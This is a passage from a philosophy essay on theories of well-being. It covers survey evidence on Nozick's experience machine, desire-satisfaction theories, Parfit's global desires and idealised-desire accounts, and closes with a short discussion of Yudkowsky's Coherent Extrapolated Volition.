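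The other versions matter more, and we can use them for a rough estimate of how many people would simply stay where they are. Suppose some people would choose reality from either starting point, some would choose the machine from either, and the rest would stay wherever they started. Nobody would always switch. In Weijers's survey, the first and third groups together made up 84%. In De Brigard's, only the first group leaves the machine. The third group is therefore 84 minus the percentage who chose reality:

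- 84 − 54 = 30%, if the man says nothing about the real life
- 84 − 41 = 43%, if he says it is quite different
- 84 − 13 = 71%, if he says they are in prison

On the first of these, just over half of people want reality wherever they start, and fewer than a third prefer whatever they're used to. On the last, inertia seems to explain nearly all the refusals. The 13% alone would therefore suggest that people hardly care about reality, which the other versions don't support.

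These estimates are very rough, because the two surveys used different students and different stories. De Brigard's sample was small, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises him for giving few details of how he ran the study. Still, the effect seems real. Half of his students chose to keep a life they had just learned was simulated rather than have a fortune and live in Monaco, which is hard to explain if contact with reality was their overriding concern.

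Their attachment to the lives they had may not have been a bias, though. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, cites Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships and may be acting rationally in their own interests. A woman who unplugs loses her daughter, as far as she can tell, even if she has been told that the daughter is simulated. But if she stays, the daughter she keeps is only part of the program. Either she thinks the experience of loving a daughter is worth keeping without a daughter, as a mental state theorist would say, or she hasn't really taken in that the daughter doesn't exist.

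To investigate this, Weijers varied the kinds of relationships available in the scenarios and surveyed people's well-being, personality, familiarity with technology and demographic background. Varying the relationships is a good way to test Smith's suggestion. If people stay to keep their friends, they should be much more willing to leave when their friends can come too. If they just dislike change, whether their friends can come should matter less. Measuring well-being is useful because a contented student has little to gain from the machine, while someone with chronic pain or depression may have a good reason to plug in even if she values reality highly.

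De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation for why people refuse Nozick's machine. The two differ, since a person who likes change may still refuse to exchange an ordinary life for one she cannot try first. He also discusses Second Life, a virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This is a weaker parallel to Nozick's machine than it looks, because the people users meet in Second Life are usually real, and they can form real friendships with them.

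### Deciding for a stranger

Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking students to choose for someone else. The stranger in his scenario has already spent half her life on an experience machine, so she is used to both options. She has had most of her enjoyable experiences on the machine. 55% of the students chose the machine for her, compared with the 16% who had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves.

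The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as further evidence of status quo bias. It may be, but Weijers's scenario also changed several other things. The stranger had already enjoyed herself on the machine for years, so students who worried that it might not work now had evidence that it did. Students also no longer had to think about leaving their own families. And people may be more willing to give up someone else's contact with reality than their own. Any of these could account for part of the change, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

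The other 45% chose the less pleasant life for a stranger who had spent half her life on the machine and enjoyed it, so they can't have been protecting their own habits or relationships. Unless they distrusted the machine or thought she had duties outside it, they seem to have believed that reality was worth some loss of pleasure to her.

Another way to remove the usual distractions is to keep pleasure equal. In Rowland's *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017), participants compared two equally pleasant lives that a stranger could lead, and more than 90% said the stranger should choose the one in touch with reality. One criticism, made in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good.

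This is a serious flaw. The freebie problem applies here too, so people who thought the lives were equal would probably have picked the real one. The finding that more than 90% of participants picked the real life is therefore compatible with almost everyone thinking that the lives were equal, or very nearly so. If those who thought the lives were equal had instead picked at random, half of them would have picked the machine. Since fewer than 10% of all participants picked it, at most 20% could have thought the lives were equal.

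Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another problem for comparisons of this kind. A real novelist or scientist gives something to other people, unlike her counterpart on a machine, so we may rate the real life more highly because it is better for everyone else. Participants telling a stranger what she *should* choose could easily have had this in mind.

### A pill instead of a tank

Hindriks and Douven offered people an experience machine, which would have them float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They also tested two less outlandish offers, an experience pill and a pill that improves overall functioning, because most people are familiar with taking pills. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the experience pill.

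The experience pill does away with the tank, but it also has a different effect from Nozick's machine, so the tank may not be what had been putting people off. The pill makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. Someone who takes it still sees her actual kitchen and talks to her actual husband, but she gives up having feelings that suit her circumstances. In this respect the pill is more like the electrodes that Smart imagined than like Nozick's machine.

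This makes the increase ambiguous. Perhaps 24% of people are afraid of machines but not of pills. Or perhaps they refuse the machine because they care about reality, and accept the pill because it doesn't replace reality. The second explanation would support Nozick. To find out, one could offer a pill that gives people two years of convincing hallucinations, and a machine that improves their mood while they go about their normal lives. People who mainly dislike the technology should prefer the pill, while those who mainly dislike illusion should prefer the machine.

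Even the experience pill was refused by 47% of participants, although it would have let them keep their families, jobs and true beliefs while feeling better. Some may have worried about addiction or about not noticing when something was wrong. Others probably disliked the idea of feeling wonderful for no reason, and contact with reality would not answer that objection. So among people who refuse the machine, "wanting reality" may mean more than one thing.

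### Whether philosophers judge better

Philosophers sometimes reply that what marketing students think doesn't matter. On this view, people who have spent years with thought experiments are better at ignoring what is irrelevant, so we should give their judgements more weight.

Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers' answers were inconsistent across versions, and only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had ignored part of the story or added to it. The philosophers' reasons included "I cannot ignore my husband and son" and "Gf would be sad", even though Nozick had said not to worry about the effect on other people.

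This inconsistency counts against the view that philosophers are good at following the instructions in thought experiments, but it isn't clearly a fault. Giving different answers to two versions is a mistake only if the versions don't differ in any way that matters, and philosophers disagree about what matters. Someone who accepts a pill that leaves her beliefs alone but refuses a machine that makes them false has a good reason for answering differently.

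Training may also introduce biases. For years, textbooks presented the machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, so a philosopher who finds it obvious that she shouldn't plug in may be repeating what she was taught. The encyclopedia adds that, because democracies value equality, anyone who claims a privileged status for philosophers' judgements has the burden of proving it. This argument is weaker, because an equal right to vote doesn't make people equally reliable about everything, and it isn't undemocratic to prefer a trained pilot. Löhr's results are a much better reason to doubt that philosophers' judgements about the machine are more reliable than other people's.

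If philosophers do have an advantage, it is probably in designing the questions. It was philosophers, not ordinary participants, who thought to compare equally pleasant lives, reverse the starting point, and separate what is good for someone from what is admirable. When answering the questions, though, philosophers were about as easily distracted as anyone else.

The philosopher Basil Smith, who proposed that people stay on the machine for the sake of their relationships, also objected to the surveys. The participants were students at English-speaking universities, who don't represent humanity, and they were imagining a choice rather than facing one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that neither point matters if the surveys are only meant to show that the familiar reaction is unreliable. If moving the starting point changes some students' answers, anyone who relies on similar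 answers already has a problem. And a calm person filling in a questionnaire may think more clearly than one standing next to a real tank.

That seems right, but it supports only the negative conclusion. Showing that *most people* value reality would require a better sample, and showing how much they value it would require a choice in which they have to give something up for it.

### Original notes and fake ones

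Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte started from a problem in economics. Economists usually assume that one option is better for someone than another if he would choose it. This doesn't work when he will never learn which one he got. In their example, the government may spend a man's taxes on a cause he likes or on one he dislikes, and he can't find out which. We can't give him a real choice between the two and keep him ignorant, because he would know which one he chose.

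Arrieta and Bolte (2023) described their experiment in *Red or Blue Pill?* before they began collecting data. Participants make decisions for another participant, whom they know as Alex. He will receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Alvin Roth. In one set, each author has handwritten a note to Alex. In the other, the notes are fakes. Participants know that Alex prefers the originals. Once he has the books, neither he nor anyone else can tell which set he received. The experimenters may or may not tell him the truth.

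Alex also gets a surprise bonus, and participants can give up some of it to get him the original notes. They answer twelve questions. In one, they choose between the originals and the fakes with no extra money attached. In others, the fakes come with extra money for Alex, from $1 to $50. Someone who sends the originals when the fakes come with $5, but sends the fakes when they come with $7, thinks the originals are worth between $5 and $7 to Alex. In another question, the extra $1 comes with the originals, which shows whether anyone would give up some of Alex's bonus to send him the fakes.

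Each participant does this twice, once for the case in which Alex will learn which books he has and once for the case in which he won't. The comparison between the two cases is what makes the experiment useful here. To see why, suppose that having his preference satisfied is worth $10 to Alex, and that when nobody tells him the truth he is 80% sure that he has the originals. Three of the measures of well-being introduced at the start then imply that the originals are worth these amounts more to him than the fakes:

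| What counts | Alex learns the truth | Alex never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Believed satisfaction | $10 | $0 |
| Actual satisfaction | $10 | $10 |
| Both at once | $10 | $8 |

If only belief counts, Alex gains nothing by paying for originals he will never know he has. If only the truth counts, he benefits equally whether or not he knows. If both count, and his confidence multiplies the benefit, originals that would be worth $10 to him if he were certain are worth $8 if he is 80% sure and $2 if he is 20% sure.

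Arrieta and Bolte also planned to vary how likely Alex thinks it is that he has the originals. This matters because people can care about both truth and belief in more than one way. One participant might value Alex having the original notes at $5 and his learning that he has them at another $5. She would pay $5 in the second case however confident Alex was. For someone who multiplies the two values, the amount should rise and fall with his confidence. Someone who cares only that Alex's beliefs are accurate should send whichever he expects, originals or fakes.

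They planned to recruit 1,500 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. About 500 would make their choices without learning anything specific about what Alex expects, and the other 1,000 would learn how likely he thinks the originals are. Participants would have to answer questions to check that they understood the set-up. They would also explain their choices in their own words so that human coders could identify those who had misunderstood. In *Forecasting experimental participants' value for satisfying preferences when beliefs are fixed* (2023), which invited others to predict the results, Arrieta and Bolte described the experiment as incentivised, meaning that the choices had real consequences.

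Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino reports in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as depending on beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality. The other 7% fit none of these groups. On average, participants also valued accurate beliefs.

So 71% gave some weight to what was really true, and about half gave some weight to what the person believed. Almost twice as many people agreed with the standard desire theory as with a mental state theory. For the desire theory group, which was the largest, a secret rescue of Ada's brother would presumably be as good for her as one she heard about. Only the 22% who agreed with a mental state theory would consider forged letters as good for her as real ones.

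This is better evidence than a survey about tanks. The choice is small and realistic, and nobody has to imagine a technology that doesn't exist or abandon a family. There is little room for status quo bias because Alex has neither set of books yet. Unlike in Rowland's comparison, where reality was free, participants who care about the truth have to pay for it, though with Alex's money rather than their own.

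But the 42% may be too high. The easiest way to get through a long list of similar questions is to answer the second set the same way as the first, and a participant who does this looks just like someone who thinks beliefs make no difference. Someone who thinks handwritten notes are worthless would also answer the same way both times, by always taking the money. On the other hand, asking the same person about both cases draws attention to the difference between them, so some participants may have changed their answers because they thought the experimenters expected it. The written explanations should help with both problems, as long as people explain themselves honestly.

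Participants may also choose the originals to avoid deceiving Alex. Sending him a forged note from a famous economist makes the participant party to a small fraud. She may give up $5 of his bonus to avoid this, even if she thinks he would enjoy the fakes just as much. Her concern for honesty would then look like a belief that reality is good for him. One could test this by having Alex agree in advance to receive one set or the other without knowing which. If participants still gave up part of his bonus for the originals, avoiding deception would be a less likely explanation.

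### What he wants and what is good for him

Satisfying Alex's preference is also different from benefiting him. The experiment works only if participants choose what is best for Alex, and Arrieta and Bolte acknowledge that they have to assume people choose for others as they would for themselves. Even if that is true, people don't always choose what is best for themselves. A participant might send the originals because Alex asked for them, just as someone might keep a promise to a dead friend without thinking it benefits the friend.

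Participants also answer three questions that address this more directly, with nothing at stake. The first is whether they would enter an experience machine. The second is about an art collective that bought an Andy Warhol drawing worth $20,000, made 999 copies that even the collective couldn't tell apart from it, mixed them all together and sold them for $250 each. Participants are asked whether the person who unknowingly got the original is better off than if they had got a copy. In the third, the government taxes John $100 to help families after a flood. He never hears of the flood, but would gladly have contributed if he had. Participants are asked whether the tax makes him better or worse off.

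The Warhol and flood questions have an advantage over Nozick's because they ask who is better off rather than what anyone would choose. The planned comparison with the choices about the books is also useful. If people who pay for Alex's original notes also say the owner of the real Warhol is better off, they probably think reality benefits Alex. If they pay for the notes but say the Warhol makes no difference, they may just be respecting Alex's wishes. The comparison would still need care, because the buyer of the drawing knew it was almost certainly a copy, whereas Alex may be fairly sure his notes are real. Bolte also lists a paper with Arrieta and the economist B. Douglas Bernheim on the welfare costs of false beliefs.

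For a hedonist, these percentages matter only as evidence about whether a widespread judgement is reliable, and that evidence is mixed. Starting points and wording change people's answers, so the 84% overstates how many have a settled preference for reality. But the 55% who chose the machine for Weijers's stranger were also responding to a story that emphasised how much she had enjoyed it, so we have no more reason to treat that figure as unbiased. Arrieta and Bolte's results suggest that many people still care about the truth in a case where the obvious sources of bias are weak.

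The numbers matter more directly to a desire theorist, because on her theory the machine is good for those who want it and bad for those who don't. About 16% or 29% of students would want it, depending on which survey she uses. But De Brigard asked his students to imagine that they were already on the machine and that nobody had asked them before connecting them. When the man at the door said nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay. Asking people outside the machine whether they would go in can't show how many would want to stay once they were there.

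## Wants that reach beyond the present feeling

Surveys can measure how many people refuse the experience machine without showing what those people want instead. Someone who refuses may want to finish her novel, to be a brave person or just not to be fooled. A desire theorist who denies that illusion can raise utility therefore has to examine what people's desires are about. If most of what people want lies outside their own minds, improving their experiences will leave most of their desires no better satisfied.

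### The thing and the feeling of having it

Nozick asks whether we would want our children to have a life much like that of Kagan's deceived businessman, in which critics only pretend to admire their art and their own children secretly detest them. He adds an explanation of the pleasure in such a life. Someone in that position is happy because he thinks his children love him, but he isn't happy about *thinking* it. He wants to be loved, and his pleasure comes from apparently having what he wants.

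Some desires are for feelings. Someone who rides a roller coaster wants the sensation of falling, not an actual fall, so a good simulation would give her what she wants. But if a father wants his daughter to recover from an illness, merely feeling that she has recovered would not give him what he wants.

This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. A skier may want real snow only for the thrill, and the machine could satisfy her fully by producing the thrill without the snow. A musician may want to feel calm only because she plays better that way, and the machine could make her feel calm but couldn't give her the real performance she wants the calm for. So the machine succeeds completely only if everything a person wants for its own sake is an experience.

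Hedonists sometimes say that everybody wants happiness, and wants everything else as a means to it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this in a 2007 essay. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

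Yudkowsky's main argument is that a consequence of an action needn't be the reason for it. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he will be in less pain, but he may have taken it mostly so that he could finish writing. Similarly, people are usually happy when they get what they want, but this doesn't show that they wanted it for the happiness. To reduce every value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence anyone ever cares about for its own sake. Yudkowsky adds that if we wanted only to feel good ourselves, it would be hard to explain how we could care about other people's happiness as an end.

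He names art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among the things he values for themselves, but he doesn't think they have value when nobody experiences them. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth nothing to him. He thinks a discovery has full value only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it. This resembles the measure that counts a desire only if it is both satisfied and believed to be satisfied.

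A hedonist can accept nearly all of this, because Yudkowsky is describing what he aims at, while hedonism about well-being is a claim about what is good for him. He could value discovery above everything, turn down the pill, and be worse off as a result. To draw conclusions about his well-being from his values, we need the desire theory or some other reason to think that people benefit from getting what they value. The essay does make it plausible that, if the desire theory is true, pills and tanks will leave many desires unsatisfied.

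### What the machine leaves out

In 1974 Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave or cowardly, kind or unkind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct.

The first reason seems the most secure. Hardly anyone would want the experience of having saved a drowning child if they didn't already care about saving children. Nozick asks in brackets why we want to do things rather than just experience doing them, but he leaves the question open.

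The second reason depends on how the machine works. Nozick thinks its occupants would make no choices, but Bramble describes a machine that only improves the options a person seems to have and lets her choose between them. If she runs into what looks like a burning house to save what looks like a child, it is hard to deny that she is brave. She still hasn't saved anybody, so the first reason applies to Bramble's machine as much as to Nozick's.

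Nozick thinks the third explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality. Someone who doesn't believe in a deeper reality may be unmoved, but Nozick's later account of contact doesn't require one. On that account, contact consists in exploring the world, responding to it and changing it. He says true beliefs aren't enough, because we value the connection. This fits the case in which somebody forges a letter to Ada and her brother happens to be safe. Her belief is true, but the letter would have been the same if he had been dead.

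Nozick then imagines more machines to test whether these reasons are complete. A transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be, as long as they remain themselves. He thinks surely nobody would use it and then plug in to the experience machine, so something matters besides experience and character. A result machine produces in the world any result the person would have produced.

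Suppose a would-be novelist uses all three of Nozick's machines. The transformation machine makes her as perceptive and talented as she would like to be. The result machine puts exactly the novel she would have written into bookshops, and people stay up all night reading it. The experience machine gives her the experience of writing it. Nozick is disturbed that these machines live our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we desire to live actively, in contact with reality.

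A desire theorist can say fairly precisely what the novelist lacks. Her desire is satisfied if she only wanted a certain book to exist, but frustrated if she wanted to write it, because she is part of what she wanted. Many of the desires people care about most also include the person who has them. A parent, for example, wants to bring up her own children, and wouldn't consider it the same if someone else did it equally well.

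This gives individuals only limited protection from a utilitarian, however. If a surgeon's patients would recover just as often with a result machine, but she would rather operate herself, then according to the desire theory she should, since nobody else loses anything. But if a slightly better machine would save two more patients a year, her desire to do the work herself would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh their lives.

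The hardest case for Nozick may be one he raises himself, in which everyone floats in the same tank and shares one coordinated illusion. He finds this less objectionable, but still objectionable. Yet the friends in the shared tank are real people who make each other laugh, and the promises they make to each other are real. Someone who wanted friendship and cared little whether their physical surroundings were real would lose little by joining them.

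### A thousand cravings and one life

Even if people want real things, they want trivial ones too, and enough satisfied trivial desires can outweigh a frustrated important one. Parfit calls theories that add up all of a person's desires "summative". He argues that they are mistaken, using the example of an addictive drug that creates a strong craving each morning and then satisfies it. He prefers theories that count only global desires, which are about a person's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole.

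Suppose a woman wants to spend her life painting, and this desire has a strength of 100. She could instead work in a sweet factory, where she would have a thousand cravings of strength 1 and satisfy them all. Frustrated desires count as negative.

| | Painting | Sweet factory |
|---|---|---|
| All desires added up | 100 | 1,000 − 100 = 900 |
| Global desires only | 100 | −100 |

Adding up all her desires favours the factory unless her desire to paint is more than 500 times as strong as a craving. With 10,000 cravings, it would have to be more than 5,000 times as strong. If only global desires count, no number of sweets makes any difference.

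The sum changes if a desire counts again on each day she has it. Suppose she has one craving a day for a thousand days. Painting is then the better choice if her desire to paint is more than half as strong as a craving. Parfit mentions that a summative theory might count duration this way, but suspects that this is a weakness. It also wouldn't help with his addict, because her regret is weaker than her craving even on a single morning.

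Parfit ignores the cravings because the addict already took the daily injections into account when she decided she would rather not be addicted. If we weigh the cravings again, we overrule her judgement about how much they matter.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the distinction is clear enough for this purpose. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, and although that was a very large desire, it wasn't about his whole life. If desires about parts of a life also count, then so does the addict's desire for one morning's injection, because the injection is a part of her life that she can consider as a whole.

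Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's example is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows when she is having it and goes on wanting it while it happens, so it is hard to see how she could fail to enjoy it. If she does enjoy it, her "addiction" resembles a taste for morning coffee, and it is no longer obvious that the drug hasn't benefited her. One could reply that Parfit's account of pleasure concerns experiences that people want to be having, and the addict might want the drug in her blood without wanting any experience of it, though that would be a strange desire in an already strange example.

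Heathwood's best objection concerns people with bad global desires. A woman's severe religious upbringing might leave her opposed to innocent pleasures such as dancing. She dances every week and loves it, but wishes on the whole that she were a person who didn't. If only global desires count, the dancing makes her life worse. Heathwood thinks it would be best for her to lose the aversion, and that if she can't, she should keep dancing despite it. That seems right. Parfit could answer that she would drop the aversion if she thought about it clearly, but then he would no longer be relying on what she actually wants.

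Parfit has a second argument for counting only global desires. He compares fifty wonderful years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If each wonderful year is worth 100 units and each dull year is worth 1, the dull life has the larger total after 5,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe the dull life would be better for him, and expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years. By the same arithmetic, a tank that kept someone very slightly contented could produce a larger total than any ordinary life if it ran for long enough.

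Heathwood thinks we should accept that the dull life is better. A hundred years that are each 95% as good as the original fifty would be worth 9,500 units instead of 5,000, and most people would surely choose them. We can then double the length again and take off another 5%. After about ninety such steps, each year is only a hundredth as good as it was at the start, though every step looks like an improvement. If each life is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. Someone who prefers every longer life to its predecessor, but still prefers the first to the last, has preferences that can't all match the facts about which life is better. So Parfit can't avoid Heathwood's conclusion by appealing to global preferences unless he rejects one of the steps.

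Counting only global desires has a mixed result for Ada. She may well want not to spend her life deceived. If so, the forged letters frustrate a desire that counts, and the comfort she takes in each letter can't make up for it. But her desire for her brother's safety still doesn't count, because it isn't about her own life. A helper who cared only about Ada's well-being would have a reason not to forge the letters but no clear reason to pay for the rescue. Heathwood makes a similar complaint about theories that ignore everything outside a person's own life. He points out that many people want their team to win as strongly as they want many things in their own lives, and that it seems good for them when their team wins.

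### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described one kind of higher-order desire, the desire people have about which of their desires should move them to act. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally, but one is content to act on the craving while the other wishes it had no power over him and feels defeated when he gives in. Frankfurt thought such desires were essential to being a person.

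He was writing about free will, but a desire theorist can apply his idea to well-being by giving more weight to the desires that people endorse. Ada's worry about her brother makes her miserable, yet she probably wants to be someone who worries about him. That weighting would explain why she seems to lose something when the drug makes her care about the bridge outside her window, even though it leaves her calm. It would also explain why people seem to benefit so little from satisfying a craving they are ashamed of.

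Endorsement might also seem to rescue the idea of ignoring desires people would rather not have. Parfit rejected that idea because it would exclude an agonised patient's desire for her pain to stop. But she doesn't disown this desire in Frankfurt's sense, because, given that she has it, she wants it to move her to get medicine. So we could ignore only the desires that people don't want to be moved by, and her agony would still be bad for her.

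Parfit's addict passes this test too. Her craving will become very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour, so she wants the craving to move her to inject. To exclude her craving, we would have to ask whether she is glad to have it at all, but that would also exclude the desire of the person in agony, who isn't glad to have it either.

It is also unclear why a desire should carry more weight just because it is about another desire. The woman who loves dancing may wish she did not want to dance. Her higher-order desire comes from sermons she heard as a child, and her desire to dance comes from enjoying it every week, so if either deserves less weight, it is surely the higher-order one. Higher-order desires can be manipulated too, since, as Zinke argued, someone who can change our desires can start with those.

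### Someone who doesn't care about reality

All these accounts rely on people having desires that the machine would frustrate, and some people may have none. Suppose Nora wants only pleasant experiences, for their own sake. She would like her life as a whole to be as pleasant as possible and is quite happy to be someone who wants that. The machine would frustrate none of her local, global or higher-order desires, so every version of the desire theory considered so far implies that plugging in would be best for her.

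Bramble finds this hard to believe. When we meet one of the rare people who would welcome the machine, he says, we don't tend to think "oh well, it would be best for them". We think they are making a mistake, and not simply a mistake about what they want. Lowe and Stenberg, in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, likewise hold that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for the desire theory too, and the first of their two objections closely follows the familiar one. With Nora as the example, it would go like this:

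1. Plugging in would not be best for Nora.
2. If the desire theory is true, it would.
3. Therefore, the desire theory is false.

The desire theorist can hardly reject the second premise, since we have stipulated what Nora wants. The first premise calls for caution because it depends on an intuition about someone very unlike most of us. People who care about reality may struggle to imagine not caring, and may be pitying Nora for a loss that only they would feel. Bramble's case is some evidence against this, because he has the intuition even though he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

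People like Nora may also be rarer than they appear. Nozick suggests that readers who say they would plug in should notice whether their first impulse was to refuse and they changed their minds only after reflecting that nothing but experience could matter. A reader who did that still cares about reality, even though her theory implies she shouldn't. Still, a desire theorist can't avoid the objection by saying that Nora is rare, because the theory is supposed to be true of everyone who could exist.

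Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it. If he is right, Nora fails to want something that would be good for her. His view might even apply to animals, which presumably have no opinion about reality as such. He warned that we can't claim that animals' felt experiences are the only limit on what we may do to them until we know what matters to people besides experience, and know that it doesn't matter for animals.

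Objective list theorists take the same approach. Parfit suggests that the good things on the list might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things might include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. Desire theorists may accept every item, since most people want the good things and want to avoid the bad ones. But a desire theorist says that deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, while an objective list theorist says that they don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. It is hard to tell who is right from most people's cases. Nora's case is useful because the theories disagree about whether she loses anything.

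Even so, an objective list doesn't guarantee that Nora should stay out, because pleasure is presumably on the list too. Suppose contact with reality is worth 40 units a year, and Nora would have 30 units of pleasure outside the machine and 100 inside. The machine is then better for her, by 100 to 70. To rule it out, a theorist has to claim that no amount of pleasure makes up for losing contact with reality, which is much stronger than claiming that contact matters.

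If the machine gave her only 60 units, she would be better off outside, where she has 70. If she were already inside and begging to stay, a utilitarian who accepts this list would have a reason to drag her out. Liberty may be on the list too, so using force would reduce her total, but if the loss were less than 10 units, pulling her out would still leave the total higher. Objective list utilitarians therefore have to explain why they shouldn't disconnect people who are happy, a problem similar to the one hedonistic utilitarians had with connecting people who refuse.

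Parfit also describes a composite view, on which it is good for someone to have knowledge, love or beauty *and* to want them strongly, but neither pleasure nor the items on the list have much value alone. He points out that hedonists often argue that, since knowledge would be no good if nobody enjoyed it, only the enjoyment has value. That doesn't follow, because two things may be valuable together even if each is worthless alone.

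On the composite view, Nora does badly both inside and outside the machine. Inside, she enjoys things that aren't real, and outside, she has real friends and knowledge but doesn't care about them. The view therefore doesn't support Bramble's judgement that she in particular would miss out *by plugging in*. It implies that she is already missing out, and that the best thing anyone could do for her would be to get her to care about the world, which would also mean changing her desires, but this time towards reality.

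The desire theorist can instead accept that the machine is best for Nora. Heathwood says something similar about a life in which a drug would make him love a city, a career and friends that don't appeal to him now. He thinks that life would be better for him than his present one if it satisfied more of his desires, but that he wouldn't choose it and that refusing wouldn't be irrational. Someone could likewise think Nora is right to plug in, while being glad not to be like her.

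This reply has some force. If we told Nora that the machine was bad for her, she could ask who minds, since she would get everything she wants and never regret it. Parfit notes that certain painkillers seem to work similarly. People who take them report that the sensation is unchanged but that they no longer dislike it, which suggests that pain is bad because it is disliked. Perhaps deception, too, is bad for people only because they object to it. But Parfit trusts people's desires about things like achievement and deception less than their likes and dislikes about their own sensations. Nora may not be an authority on whether it matters that her friends exist, even though she is one on whether her bath is too hot.

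## What people would want if they knew more

Nora knows what the machine is and wants it anyway. Most people's desires are less secure than hers, because they depend on beliefs that may be wrong. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. Getting what she wants wouldn't be good for her. People can also fail to want something that would benefit them. Someone who has never tried pineapple may not want it, even if she would love it.

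Cases like these have persuaded many desire theorists to count idealised desires, the ones a person would have with more information and better reasoning, instead of the ones she has now. Let $s^*$ be how strongly an idealised Ada would want something, and keep $t$ for whether it really is the case. Her well-being is then

$$\sum s^* \cdot t$$

Not every mistaken desire calls for this change. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Ahmed, who wants to leave home at six because he wrongly believes that he would otherwise miss his seven o'clock train. He wants to leave at six only to catch the train, so most desire theorists already ignore that desire. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, would treat all such disappointments the same way. On his view, if the marriage makes the woman miserable, that is a sign that she never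 wanted it for its own sake. Idealising adds something only if information can change what people want for its own sake.

### From a perfect forecast to an informed adviser

Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, contains an early version of this idea. Sidgwick says that if we explain "good" in terms of desire, we should identify it with what a person would desire if she thought she could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The emotional forecast is hard to make. A couple deciding whether to have a child can learn all the statistics about parents' sleep and still not know how they will feel when the baby wakes them at three in the morning.

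Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes "cognitive psychotherapy", a procedure for reaching the desires a person would have if they knew more. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and a desire counts as rational if it would survive this. A man who hoards money because he grew up poor might lose the urge if he reminded himself, each time he felt it, that he now has plenty. Brandt wants only the facts to change people's desires, so he rules out rewards, praise and the influence of people with prestige.

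John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in what they do, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing rationally. He thought utilitarians should add up only true preferences, and should leave out any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

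However, it can be a mistake to ask what an idealised person would want for herself. A tourist lost in Naples needs a map. If she knew everything, she wouldn't want one, but it doesn't follow that a map wouldn't help her. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a way round it that Peter Railton suggested in 1986. We give an actual person, A, full information about himself and his circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The result is A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's position. The tourist's fully informed self would know the way to the station, but would still want the actual tourist to look for a map because she is lost.

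### Extrapolating everyone together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more ambitious kind of idealisation as the goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He feared that such a system would pursue whatever goal its programmers chose and ignore everything they had forgotten to mention. He argued that they should have it work out what people would want if they knew more, instead of giving it a list of moral principles.

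Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his *volition*. Here Fred lacks only one fact, but he might also want something different if he thought for longer, or if he were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. If he became that person, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

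Yudkowsky would also extrapolate people's effects on each other, since people grow up among others. The system would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about much else. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

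### What information can and can't undo

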